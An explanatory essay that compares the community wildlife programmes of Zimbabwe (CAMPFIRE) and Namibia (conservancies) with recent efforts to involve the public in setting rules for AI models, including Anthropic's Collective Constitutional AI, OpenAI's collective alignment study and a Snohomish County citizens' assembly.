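# What community-based natural resource management teaches about collective decisions on AI

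## How community wildlife programmes work in Zimbabwe and Namibia

Community-based natural resource management (CBNRM) gives a local community some rights over the wildlife, forests or other resources it lives among, and some of the income from them. Governments in southern Africa adopted it from the 1980s onwards, mainly for large wild animals, because foreign hunters and tourists will pay a lot to shoot or see them. The two best-known programmes are Zimbabwe's Communal Areas Management Programme for Indigenous Resources (CAMPFIRE), which began in the late 1980s, and Namibia's conservancies, which are community bodies with legal rights over wildlife and tourism. Both operate on communal land, where rural families farm and graze livestock under customary rights and have no title they could sell.

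### Wildlife as state property

Colonial governments treated wild animals as state property. In what is now Zimbabwe, the state managed the animals and rarely granted the licences people needed to make money from them (Frost and Bond, 2006, *CAMPFIRE and payments for environmental services*). Chief Kenamurire Kasaona, a traditional leader in Namibia, describes the same rule there in *Sharing space*, an article by the conservation organisation WWF.

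For a farmer next to a national park, the rule meant losses with no return. Elephants ate the crops, lions took livestock, and both sometimes killed people. If a foreign hunter paid to shoot one of those elephants, the fee went to the government. The farmer could not lawfully sell the animal and had no say in whether anyone hunted it. Farmers on both commercial and communal land came to see wildlife as a pest, which they could get rid of by clearing the bush and planting it. A former CAMPFIRE coordinator recalled in a publication of IIED, a London research institute for environment and development, that by the late 1980s the state conservation agency was weakening daily and wildlife had to compete on equal terms with "the cow and the plough".

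Zimbabwe's government first tried sharing wildlife revenue with rural communities without giving them a say in decisions. Under Project Windfall (Wildlife Industries for All), the central government collected hunters' fees from communal land and the proceeds of ivory and skins from animals that rangers had shot for raiding crops. It was supposed to spend this money on development projects in the district it came from, but according to Frost and Bond, many of the projects went to places other than those where the animals did the damage. People living beside the parks received some meat from culls, but not enough to make them tolerate the animals, and they had no part in managing the wildlife. The planners concluded that any later scheme would have to transfer real rights to the people on the land.

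### CAMPFIRE's legal design

The model for that transfer came from private farms. Zimbabwe's Parks and Wild Life Act of 1975 let private landholders, then mostly settlers of European origin, profit from the wildlife on their land, for example by selling hunts or live animals. In 1960 the country had three game ranches, on 350 km² of land; by the early 1990s it had more than 216, on 37,000 km². These figures start fifteen years before the Act, so it does not explain all of the growth, but Frost and Bond think it helped greatly.

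In 1982, two years after independence, the government amended the Act so that rural communities could obtain "appropriate authority", the legal status that allows its holder to use wildlife commercially. The amendment did not specify who would hold that status on a community's behalf. The programme's original 1986 design proposed that villagers would voluntarily form Natural Resource Co-operatives, each in charge of the wildlife, woodland, water and grazing in a defined area. Officials were reluctant to let co-operatives receive and distribute revenue, and agreed to give authority only to the district councils, the lowest accountable tier of government. The councils also opposed the co-operatives, which they saw as a threat to their power and finances. The first two councils took on the role in 1989, and in 1991 they and ten others received formal authority.

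The district councils, which later became rural district councils, have held the wildlife rights ever since. Villages, including those whose fields elephants raid, do not hold these rights and are not legal persons under the scheme, so they cannot enter binding contracts, sue or be sued. Frost and Bond count 37 districts with appropriate authority at the programme's peak, of which only 12 earned regular income from wildlife. Jonga (2014), in *Trophy imports suspension impact on Campfire communities*, put programme membership higher, at 58 of the country's 60 districts, with 16 of them major hunting areas.

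Zimbabwe changed the law again on 1 December 2025, when the president signed an amendment that The Herald's *Unpacking the Parks, Wildlife Management Amendment Act* describes as adding to the older Act, not replacing it. The Parliament of Zimbabwe's *Parks and Wildlife Amendment Act* (2025) lets the national parks authority make a community a "delegated appropriate authority" and calls the land this covers a community conservancy. The parks authority still sets the hunting quota each year and can fine a community that exceeds it. The Act also sets up a relief fund for people injured by wild animals and for the families of those killed, financed by a quota of its own and a 0.5% levy on wildlife businesses. The fund does not cover lost crops or cattle. Campaigners in NewsDay's *Campaigners blast new wildlife law for overlooking humans* called it a poor substitute for the compensation that people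 in wildlife districts had demanded for decades.

### The route of a hunting fee

A hunting fee under CAMPFIRE starts with a quota. Officials estimate how many animals of a species live in the area, usually by aerial census for larger species, and multiply that by a fraction of the yearly growth rate, normally half. A population of 1,000 elephants growing by 4% a year would yield a quota of 20. In the system Frost and Bond describe, the wildlife department and the district's representatives negotiated the final figure.

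The council then leases the hunting area to a safari operator, a company that sells hunts mostly to foreign clients. The operator pays a yearly fee for the concession and a trophy fee for each animal shot. Early leases followed standard government rates. Prices rose sharply when councils began to put the leases out to open tender. In Hurungwe district, the annual price went from 172,000 to 654,000 Zimbabwean dollars. Nearly all of this money goes to the council first, because the council is the seller.

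The council then divides the revenue under guidelines that do not bind it. The original guidelines set aside at least 50% for the communities and at most 35% for wildlife management, such as fire control and game scouts, and let the council keep 15% as a levy. Conservation Force, an American group that promotes hunting, reports a later formula of at least 55% for the wards, 41% for the council and 4% for the CAMPFIRE Association, the councils' national body.

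According to Zoutnet's *Campfire project a handy source of income for council* (2012), one council earned US$169,900 from that year's hunting concessions. It sent 4% to the association and split the rest equally with communities that included Tshipise, Masera and Shashe. The communities received US$81,516, or 48% of the total. Under the 55% formula they would have received about US$93,400.

The money reaches people through the ward, a unit of about six villages with roughly 100 households each. Wards have no other means of raising revenue. Frost and Bond found that Binga's council gave something to every ward, whether or not it had wildlife, while Guruve's paid wards according to what their land had earned. Residents have mostly put the money into schools, clinics, boreholes and grinding mills, because there was usually too little to be worth dividing among households. Councils pay in arrears,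 and some have paid late or not in full. Some safari operators responded by paying the community its share directly and the council only its own share.

### Namibia's conservancies

Namibia had a similar inequality. Under a 1975 ordinance, the owner of a fenced farm of at least 1,000 hectares also owned the huntable game on it, but people on communal land had no such right. The Parliament of Namibia's *Nature Conservation Amendment Act, 1996* gave them equivalent rights on condition that they organised themselves. The environment ministry's notice, *Commencement of the Nature Conservation Amendment Act, 1996* (1997), brought the law into force on 29 April 1997.

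Any group of people living on communal land may apply to the minister to have the area declared a conservancy. The application must contain the names of the members of a committee, the committee's constitution and a statement of the area's boundaries. The minister then has to be satisfied on several points:

- The committee represents the community that lives in the area.
- Its constitution provides for the sustainable use of game.
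- It can manage money, and has a suitable method for distributing the benefits equitably among members of the community.
- The boundaries are clear, with the views of the regional council taken into account.
- The land is not under lease and is not already a park or reserve.

If the application passes these tests, and any others that regulations add, the minister must register the conservancy, but may attach conditions and may later withdraw recognition. Before withdrawing it, the minister must give the committee written reasons and a chance to reply, though the final decision is at the minister's discretion.

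A registered conservancy gains the same rights over game as a private landowner, without having to build a fence. It can sell hunts, distribute the meat, develop tourism and partner with lodge companies, but it does not gain the land. In their *Legal Review to Strengthen the Tenure for Conservancies on Communal Land*, Nakamhela and Mendelsohn point out that the conservancy law gives residents no tenure and no power to stop wealthy outsiders from bringing in cattle or fencing off pasture. Conservancies do have a small say in land decisions. Under the Parliament of Namibia's *Communal Land Reform Act, 2002*, the conservancies in a land board's area nominate one of its members, and the board may not grant a lease whose purpose would defeat a conservancy's management plan. Mining rights inside conservancies are also a persistent source of conflict.

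| | CAMPFIRE, Zimbabwe | Conservancies, Namibia |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the rights over game | Rural district council | Conservancy committee, for the community |
| Who contracts with hunting and tourism companies | The council, in most cases | The conservancy |
| Who receives the income first | The council, in most cases | The conservancy |
| Who decides how to divide it | The council, under non-binding guidelines | The committee and the members' annual meeting |
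| What the community holds in the land itself | Customary use, without clear property rights | Customary use, without ownership |

*The State of Community Conservation in Namibia* (2025), published jointly by the environment ministry (MEFT) and the association of organisations that support conservancies (NACSO), lists five standards that conservancies must keep meeting after registration: hold an annual general meeting, distribute benefits according to a plan, report on the use of game, present financial reports and elect the committee as the constitution provides. The ministry also wants at least half of a conservancy's income to go to community benefits. Kaira's *Community hunting yields over 250 tonnes of meat* reports that just over half of conservancies met all the key requirements in the 2024/25 financial year.

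Namibia's programme grew from four conservancies in 1998 to 86 at the end of 2023, when they managed 166,179 km², a fifth of the country. Smit's *Namibia shows how communities can protect nature and boost livelihoods* reports the environment minister's March 2026 count of 87 conservancies and 48 community forests, which together cover more than 186,000 km², or about 60.7% of communal land. The minister also gave a figure of 244,587 residents, which the ministry probably carried forward from 2023, since the two years' figures are identical. WWF's *Namibia for Life* puts the number above 283,000. Both are counts of residents, not registered members.

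Other African countries have their own versions. In Botswana, villages form trusts that lease wildlife areas from the state and sell hunting or tourism rights to companies. In Zambia, community boards employ their own scouts under the *Zambia Wildlife Act, 2015*. Conservation Force lists Zambian sharing rules that give communities 50% of game fees and 20% of concession fees. Tanzanian villages can jointly set land aside as a Wildlife Management Area and run it through an association. Kenya bans sport hunting, so its conservancies, on both community and private land, depend mainly on tourism and donors.

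### Terms for judging the programmes

Devolution is the transfer of decision rights to a lower level that can use them without asking permission. A ministry that gives a local office new tasks but keeps the final decision has not devolved anything. Zimbabwe devolved the leasing of hunting areas only as far as the district council. A review for IIED therefore criticised CAMPFIRE for not passing "meaningful rights of ownership to ward and village". Namibia went a level lower, though the minister can still withdraw recognition from any committee.

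Benefit-sharing is the division of income, jobs, meat or services from a resource among the people who live with it. MEFT and NACSO sort the benefits into cash dividends, benefits in kind such as game meat, and social benefits such as schools and health services. A government can share benefits without devolving any authority, as happened in Project Windfall.

Elite capture occurs when local leaders, officials or other well-placed people take over shared benefits or decisions. Frost and Bond mention jobs given to relatives and project equipment taken for personal use, but note that the evidence is largely anecdotal. Annual meetings and committee elections are meant to prevent this through downward accountability, which means that leaders must report to the people they act for and can be removed by them.

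A veto is a right to refuse that the other side cannot override. If a village had a veto, it could turn down a safari company and the council would have to drop the lease. Under CAMPFIRE, the council is the legal authority and can sign the lease anyway. Namibia's rule against leases that would defeat a conservancy's plan comes closer to a veto, but the land board, not the conservancy, judges whether a lease would do so.

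Legitimacy gives people subject to a decision good reason to accept it even when they disagree. Suppose a herder wants cash, but the annual meeting votes for a borehole. The herder has a reason to go along with the result if the meeting was open and the accounts were honest, but not if three committee members settled the matter in private, even if the borehole is just as useful. Namibia's prime minister, in Windhoek Observer's *Namibia launches funding plan for conservancies*, said that community empowerment must be "genuine and transformative rather than symbolic". In Zimbabwe, Frost and Bond report, councils' failure to pass on the communities' share caused enough anger to threaten the whole programme.

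### Why the record may bear on AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) resemble the state in one respect. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic decides how its models should behave and where to release them, and many of the people affected have no part in the decision. Some developers have begun to ask the public for its views. Zimbabwe and Namibia have several decades of experience with what happens when an authority opens up its decisions in this way, including who gets the money and whether the people it invites to take part can refuse anything.

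The research on CAMPFIRE and the conservancies covers elephants, hunting leases and village budgets, not AI, so the comparison with AI is an inference. A ward is a few hundred households in one place, and many residents know each other and can see whether the school has a new roof. The users of an AI model live in many countries and mostly never meet, so applying a finding about wards to them requires a separate argument.

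## How the public is consulted about AI today

### Who decides how a model behaves

Staff at the companies that build the leading AI models decide how a model should behave and when the public can use it. They write the intended behaviour in a model specification, a set of rules that guides training and that testers can use to check the finished model. OpenAI first published its version, the Model Spec, in 2024, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution.

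Much of the Model Spec covers what a model should do when instructions from OpenAI, the developers who build products on the model and its users conflict. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), every rule and instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the one that ranks higher. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, so the model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever reason the user gives. Most of the other rules are defaults, which users can change. For example, the model should not normally be abusive, but it should generally write a comic insult if a user asks for one.

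The document also contains worked examples for difficult cases. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan and counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the venture ethically, though a public health official might well want the model to ask.

At OpenAI, employees settle such cases. Any of them can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, dozens have written parts of it, and a broad group from different departments approves the final wording. Outsiders can read and criticise the text, and OpenAI says this has led to many changes, but they have no vote.

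A successful proposal changes the text of the Model Spec before it changes the models. OpenAI tries to keep the text up to three months ahead of what its models do, and acknowledges that the models in use do not fully match it. Training may lag behind a revision or have unintended effects, and it cannot cover every situation. In March 2026 the company published a set of tests, the Model Spec Evals, to track how far its models depart from the text.

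OpenAI addresses release in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which describes the safeguards the company requires as its models' capabilities become riskier. None of the three consultations described below asked the public whether or when a company should release a model, though there is a proposal for a global assembly on the pace of AI.

### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. The models are long out of date, but the procedure is still worth studying closely because at almost every step the researchers had to make a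 choice that affected the outcome.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had produced more junk answers. People who had never come across the technology therefore had no say in its rules.

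Participants went to Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add statements of their own. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on lines such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could write one themselves. They did not discuss the statements with one another. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. In the end participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per statement.)

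The researchers then cut the 1,127 statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they judged irrelevant, and reworded other statements so they could keep them. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything.

To choose among the 275, they used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the score multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement:

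GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 95% of one group but only 20% of the other agreed, it would score 0.19. A statement that a smaller group rejects therefore scores low even if a large majority supports it.

The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they expected training to work better with a text of similar length. This set the cut-off at 0.723, so the statement that scored 0.72 in the example above would have just missed it. The researchers merged overlapping statements and rewrote each one as an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished public constitution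 had 75 principles.

Some statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should have emotion", failed because few people liked them. Others failed because they split the two groups, including one that AI should put the common good above individual rights and one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both came from the researchers' starting list. The list also included statements on free speech and on the needs of marginalised communities, which have no close counterparts among the 75 principles. A score that rewards agreement will tend to leave out the questions that divide people most, and someone else then has to answer them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

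Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the 75 public principles alongside the company's 58, and puts the overlap in concepts and values at roughly 50%. The public text has more about objectivity, impartiality and people with disabilities. It also tends to describe desired behaviour, while the company's text more often lists behaviour to avoid. The company's text draws on documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and has principles with no close match in the public text, including one against giving the impression of medical authority.

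The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two did almost equally well on tests of language (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the company's model) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both rated the company's model slightly more harmless, and their ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness. On a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability.

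Although the public model was trained on rules from a broad sample of Americans, it matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the company's version did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined more often to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which would not answer an opinion poll the way a person does.

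The models also differed in ways the participants may not have expected. Asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why it was real, while the company's model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. One of the 75 principles was "Choose the response that is least scary", and when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the company's model wrote one. Participants had voted on the principle without seeing how it would affect such requests. Huang and colleagues suggest that future exercises should show participants examples of model behaviour.

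Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project set the question for participants, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Their researchers selected, merged and reworded the statements, so they also decided the final text. As they had told participants, the process produced rules for training a chatbot, but it did not oblige Anthropic to use those rules in a product. Huang and colleagues point out that their method does not cover a developer's organisational and governance decisions.

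### OpenAI's 2025 study

In August 2025, OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than propose rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. A third of the participants were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each prompt came with four answers: three that the company had generated to represent different opinions, and one from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored a list of criteria and added their own. Each person did this for five to 20 prompts. Reacting to actual answers rather than an abstract rule makes a surprise like the scary story less likely.

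Participants never read the Model Spec, so OpenAI compared their views with it indirectly. It built the Model Spec Ranker, a model that was given the Model Spec and ranked the same four answers according to it. On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

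The 80% figure measures how often people's preferences matched one model's reading of the Model Spec, not how many people approve of the Spec. OpenAI notes that that model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training. The figure also depends on the prompts, which OpenAI picked.

OpenAI concentrated on the largest disagreements and tried two ways of turning them into changes to its Model Spec. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, then a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher concluded from one conversation that people would want the model to pick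 up indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. But OpenAI expects the researcher-led method to break down as the number of participants grows, because a researcher can read only so many responses.

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, changes already under way and risks that the rankings could not show, such as the chance that a more permissive rule would help someone manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. It then published which proposals it had accepted and which it had not.

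There is a reasonable case for leaving the final decision to a review of this kind, because participants judged one answer at a time and nobody asked them to consider, for example, what a rule permitting erotica might mean for children. But OpenAI could have raised that concern with them and asked whether they still wanted the change. It did not check its final proposals with participants, which it lists as a limitation of the study. It also concedes that a process with so many automated steps may not offer enough legitimacy.

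OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority levels. The public therefore had the most influence over defaults, many of which a user can already change with a single instruction, and the least over rules that no user can change.

OpenAI set the questions, wrote the final text, and was bound only by the changes it had decided to accept. A rural district council under CAMPFIRE is in a similar position when it hears the wards' views on a hunting lease and then signs the lease it prefers. This comparison is an inference, and the two cases differ in at least one way. CAMPFIRE's non-binding guidelines specified what share councils should pass on, while OpenAI has no equivalent figure for how much public input it should accept. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI said it was investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to shape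 its models, but its staff still had final approval.

### The Snohomish County assembly

In 2026, the council of Snohomish County, north of Seattle in Washington State, wanted to know what rules should apply when county staff use AI models. The county held a citizens' assembly (usually called a civic assembly in the US), in which residents chosen by lottery study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. The organisers believe it was the first such assembly on AI.

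The council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use the process, according to *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, HeraldNet. Two councilmembers, the Republican Nate Nehring and the Democrat Jared Mead, then suggested AI as the subject. The organisers say AI was chosen because of news reports that city officials in Everett, the county seat, had used ChatGPT for a variety of tasks.

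Civic Genius, a non-profit programme that runs such assemblies, posted 15,000 invitations to random addresses and selected a representative group from the people who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The programme paid each member $500 and provided childcare so that people who would not normally attend a council meeting could take part.

Sources differ on how many residents took part. The National Civic League, which Civic Genius belongs to, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of a public discussion about the assembly, both give 40. Two reports by journalists who covered the assembly, KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (2026), give 29. The most likely explanation is that the organisers selected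 40 and fewer attended.

The group met over three weekends in May and June. It heard from law professors, company executives and a former prime minister of Norway. It also went through a list of AI tools the county already had, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and Cora, which helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. KNKX reports that some members were surprised, and that one asked why they were there if the county was already using these tools. No county employee spoke to the assembly. The county executive's office said it had kept staff away to protect the independence of the process. But Nehring had wanted the IT department to take part, and several members would have liked to question the people whose work they were writing rules for.

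Unlike the participants in OpenAI's study, the members wrote the proposals themselves, from scratch. They pinned their ideas to the walls and commented on one another's with sticky notes. One group suggested that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others thought 5% would be more appropriate. On the last day the members voted anonymously by phone, and a proposal needed 80% support to pass.

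Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions and the county to tell residents whenever they are dealing with an AI system, including when staff use one to answer an email. They also asked for legal recourse if the county leaks a resident's data, and for a human oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. A proposal that the county should use AI to help employees and not to replace whole departments got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, one short of the 80% needed to pass. Proposals with more than half the votes but less than 80% still went into the final report, labelled "broad support".

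However, the members could not change the question, which organisers call the remit. Here it covered the county government's own use of AI. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, told KNKX that facilitators brought the discussion "back on point" whenever someone raised the environmental harm from data centres. The organisers said they had to focus on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations in their spare time, and after some argument the facilitators added them to the report as an appendix.

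The recommendations do not bind the council. The editorial in HeraldNet said the council would be expected to hold public hearings and then state which proposals it would and would not adopt, and why. Mead told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt everything and that any policy is "bound to get churned and amended", but that it would be a disappointment if the council filed the recommendations away. Some participants doubted that the council would take them seriously. But they have a means of pressure that OpenAI's participants lack, because the county's residents elect the council.

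The assembly was due to present its report on 8 July 2026. Within a week the council had formally recognised its work, according to *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026). This recognition did not amount to adopting the recommendations. The announcement for the New America discussion on 2 November, at which both councilmembers were to speak, gave the number of recommendations approved but mentioned no county law or policy based on them.

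## The case for giving communities full rights

The consultations described in the last section let people state their views but left the decision with a company or a council. Some of the researchers who know southern Africa's wildlife programmes best would expect little from this. Marshall Murphree directed the Centre for Applied Social Sciences at the University of Zimbabwe. Brian Child, a geographer at the University of Florida, worked on programmes in Zimbabwe and Zambia, and Brian Jones, a consultant, has written about the region with both of them. All three argue that communities manage wildlife well when they have the right to make the decisions and keep the income, and that most failures happen because governments handed over only some of these rights.

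### Murphree's principle

In *Communities as Institutions for Resource Management* (1991), Murphree argues that people manage their environment when they think the benefits of doing so exceed the costs. The costs include lost crops and cattle, as well as the cotton a household could have grown on land it leaves to buffalo. The household needs a return at least as large as these costs, and it needs to see where the return comes from. When the central government sent hunting money back to the districts as grants, residents took it for a hand-out. They thought the amount depended on how loudly they had complained, not on how well they had looked after the animals.

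Murphree derived a rule from this: "The unit of proprietorship should be the unit of production, management and benefit." Proprietorship here means a recognised right to decide whether, how and how much to use a resource, and to keep the full benefit and spend it as the holders choose. The state can remain the legal owner of the elephants, but the people who put up with them, patrol the bush and receive the money should make the decisions, because they will suffer the consequences of bad ones.

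CAMPFIRE separates these roles by giving the rights to district councils. Private ranchers have combined them since 1975, and Murphree attributes the growth of game ranching largely to that. The comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because a rancher has title to the land and does not need a hundred neighbours to agree.

Murphree also wanted the group to be as small as practicable. He thought large organisations make inefficiency, corruption and the evasion of responsibility more likely. In a small group with a long shared history, members all meet from time to time and can enforce rules through peer pressure. His example is Kanyurira, a ward in the Zambezi Valley with 60 households in 1988. In 1990 each household received Z$200 from hunting, equal to 56% of what it earned from cotton. Residents who had seen snaring an animal as defiance of the state came to see it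 as theft from their neighbours, because it reduced everyone's dividend.

Murphree did not expect officials to hand over such rights willingly. At a conference in Nairobi in 1989, he suggested that every level of a bureaucracy seeks authority from the level above and resists passing it to the level below. Nobody there could think of an exception, and colleagues began to call this "Murphree's Law". He also described a trap in which officials do not trust villages to make decisions because they have no experience of it, and villages cannot gain that experience until officials give them the responsibility. He later used the term "aborted devolution" for programmes that stall in this way.

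This explanation can be applied to almost any failure, since a critic can nearly always find some right that the government kept. Testing it requires places where communities did get full rights, and in 1991 Murphree had two success stories, one of which had begun only that January. His argument also depends on wildlife earning people more than other uses of the land. He says himself that a community is more likely to succeed when it starts with a resource of high financial value.

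### Ostrom's eight design principles

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom had done much to shape Murphree's field. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared arrangements for sharing pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water, some of them centuries old, and identified eight features of those that lasted. The wildlife examples below come from other work, mostly Murphree's paper and Arthur Hoole's study of Namibia's Ehi-rovipuka Conservancy, a chapter in Sowman and Wynberg's *Governance for Justice and Environmental Sustainability*.

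1. The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries. In Ehi-rovipuka, a task force of villagers helped to negotiate the borders with neighbouring communities, and 80% of the people Hoole interviewed knew the borders or at least which villages lay inside them.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who bear more of the cost get more of the benefit. Beitbridge district in Zimbabwe shared out its hunting income according to where the hunting took place, so the village of Chikwarakwara received Z$60,000 of Z$96,000.
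3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them. Residents of Kanyurira drew up their own land-use plan, which kept 20 of the ward's 400 km² for homes and fields behind an electric fence and left the rest to wildlife.
4. Monitors are users of the resource or answer to the users. Kanyurira's plan provided for patrols by game scouts from the community, and residents demanded a full account of the animals shot from the council and the safari operator.
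5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. A conservancy might, for instance, warn a member over a first snare, withhold game meat after a second and stop the cash dividend after a third.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. In 1989 a workshop on a private game ranch in Beitbridge discussed the rancher's conflict with neighbouring villagers, who were poaching his grass and wildlife. Ostrom had something more permanent in mind, but the meeting persuaded the district's leaders to try managing wildlife themselves.
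7. Governments respect the users' right to organise. Namibia's minister must register a conservancy that meets the legal tests, though the power to withdraw recognition later makes this a weak example.
8. Where a resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation share the work. Elephants cross the land of many villages, so the government sets hunting quotas for conservancies that carry out their own patrols and counts.

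Murphree allows for the last principle by having larger bodies coordinate and regulate. Hoole thinks Namibia needs more of this, because the animals of the semi-arid north-west range far beyond any single conservancy.

Ostrom's list describes eight features that lasting arrangements had in common, but a new programme designed with all eight may not last. The features also depend on users being able to tell who is taking what and to keep outsiders away, which may not be possible with AI.

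### Village meetings and elected committees

Child thinks a community can hold full rights and still govern itself badly. Child and Barnes (2010), in *The conceptual evolution and practice of community-based natural resource management*, want governments first to stop undervaluing wildlife through fees, central control of revenue and subsidies for other land uses, and then to devolve property rights. In their view, devolution requires accountable government within the community, which Child and three colleagues discuss in another chapter of Sowman and Wynberg's book.

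Wild animals need large areas, so villages have reason to join together. They usually form an organisation of 500 to 5,000 adults, which elects a committee to run the programme and control the budget. Members can hold the committee to account at an annual general meeting and in elections every two or three years.

According to the chapter, these checks are often formalities in practice. Many members cannot get to the meeting, and those who do have little chance to speak. If everyone spoke for two minutes, a meeting of 3,000 adults would last 100 hours, while a meeting of 150 would last five. The committee also controls the agenda and the information. Child and colleagues call the result committee-based management. They have seen meetings spend two days on minor business before someone read out the budget, too fast and in too much detail for anyone to follow.

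Supporters of full community rights would prefer villages to make the decisions, with perhaps 100 to 300 people meeting under a tree. The whole meeting decides the budget and tells the committee to carry it out, and the committee reports back on what it spent.

Advocates of full rights treat the village of Chikwarakwara, in Beitbridge district, as their model. The district council had noticed that a farmer who sold a cow could spend the money as he liked, while the money from a buffalo that a foreign client shot went to the government or the district. It decided to treat the two alike. The village registered 149 households and debated for four days what to do with its Z$60,000. The district administrator objected that controlling the money was his job, but the councillors won and carried the cash into the meeting in a wire basket. Each household collected Z$400, then put Z$170 in a bucket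 for a grinding mill and Z$30 in another for the school. (In Murphree's account, each also paid Z$60 in overdue school building fees.) People saw the whole sum and then gave part of it back for purposes they had chosen.

The case for full rights assumes that the group is small enough to meet and that someone outside it will protect the procedure. In Zambia's Luangwa Valley, much less money went missing once village meetings controlled the budgets, but an outside project audited the accounts. It paid each village its yearly share only after the village had held its elections and reported its spending to its members. The village could then spend the money on anything. Child and colleagues spent more than two decades managing and studying such programmes, so they know them well but are hardly impartial.

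### Collective control of AI

Researchers have made comparable demands about AI. They do not discuss wildlife, so the comparisons with it here are inferences.

Murphree's definition of proprietorship begins with the right to decide whether to use a resource at all, a right that none of the three consultations in the last section offered. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, put that decision first. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining conflicting preferences into one decision, and ask who takes part at each stage of building an AI system, which decisions are open to them and how their input affects the result. The stages run from authorising a use, through choosing the data and training objectives, to approving release and adjusting the system afterwards.

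At the first stage, the people affected could vote against a system or set conditions for its release. Suppose five groups name the highest error rate they would accept in software that filters job applications: 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%. The average is 10.2% and the median, the middle value, is 3%. If the last group raised its figure to 90%, the average would rise to 20.2%, but the median would stay at 3%. Bachmann and colleagues suggest median-based rules because such rules limit what a group can gain by exaggerating.

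For the question of effect, they treat a finished AI system as a function:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

If an AI system gives the same answer to a request whatever preferences the affected people or groups state, they have no control over the answer, even if they have filled in many surveys. Other tests are harder to pass. One, called participation, requires that stating a preference never leaves a person with an answer they consider worse than the one they would have got by staying silent. Testers could run the system on many requests and count the violations.

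The framework assumes that some public oversight and regulation of AI is necessary, and refers readers elsewhere for the debate. It does not settle who the affected people are. That is a large gap by Murphree's standard, because Chikwarakwara had to decide who counted as a household before it could divide anything. The paper also does not propose an institution that could make a developer comply.

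### The Right to AI

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Right to AI* that everyone affected by AI has a right to help shape and govern it. Existing proposals, such as a right to an explanation of an automated decision, let individuals question or correct what a system has done to them. Mushkani and colleagues want a "power right", which would let communities help set a system's objectives, its use of data and the risks it may take.

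They arrange the possibilities in four tiers. In the lowest, people are consumers who may fill in a feedback form. In the second, companies use some public input in processes they own, and the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises roughly belong here. In the third, governments set the rules. In the fourth, citizens have considerable authority, for example through cooperatives that own training data and assemblies that oversee deployment. Experts would still handle technical parameters in fields such as aviation and medicine, within aims the community sets.

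The argument depends on the premise that AI is infrastructure for society, like utilities or schools. Mushkani and colleagues say that infrastructure affects society broadly, is essential to daily life and requires collective management. The third property comes close to assuming the conclusion, because someone who thinks companies should run AI will deny that it requires collective management.

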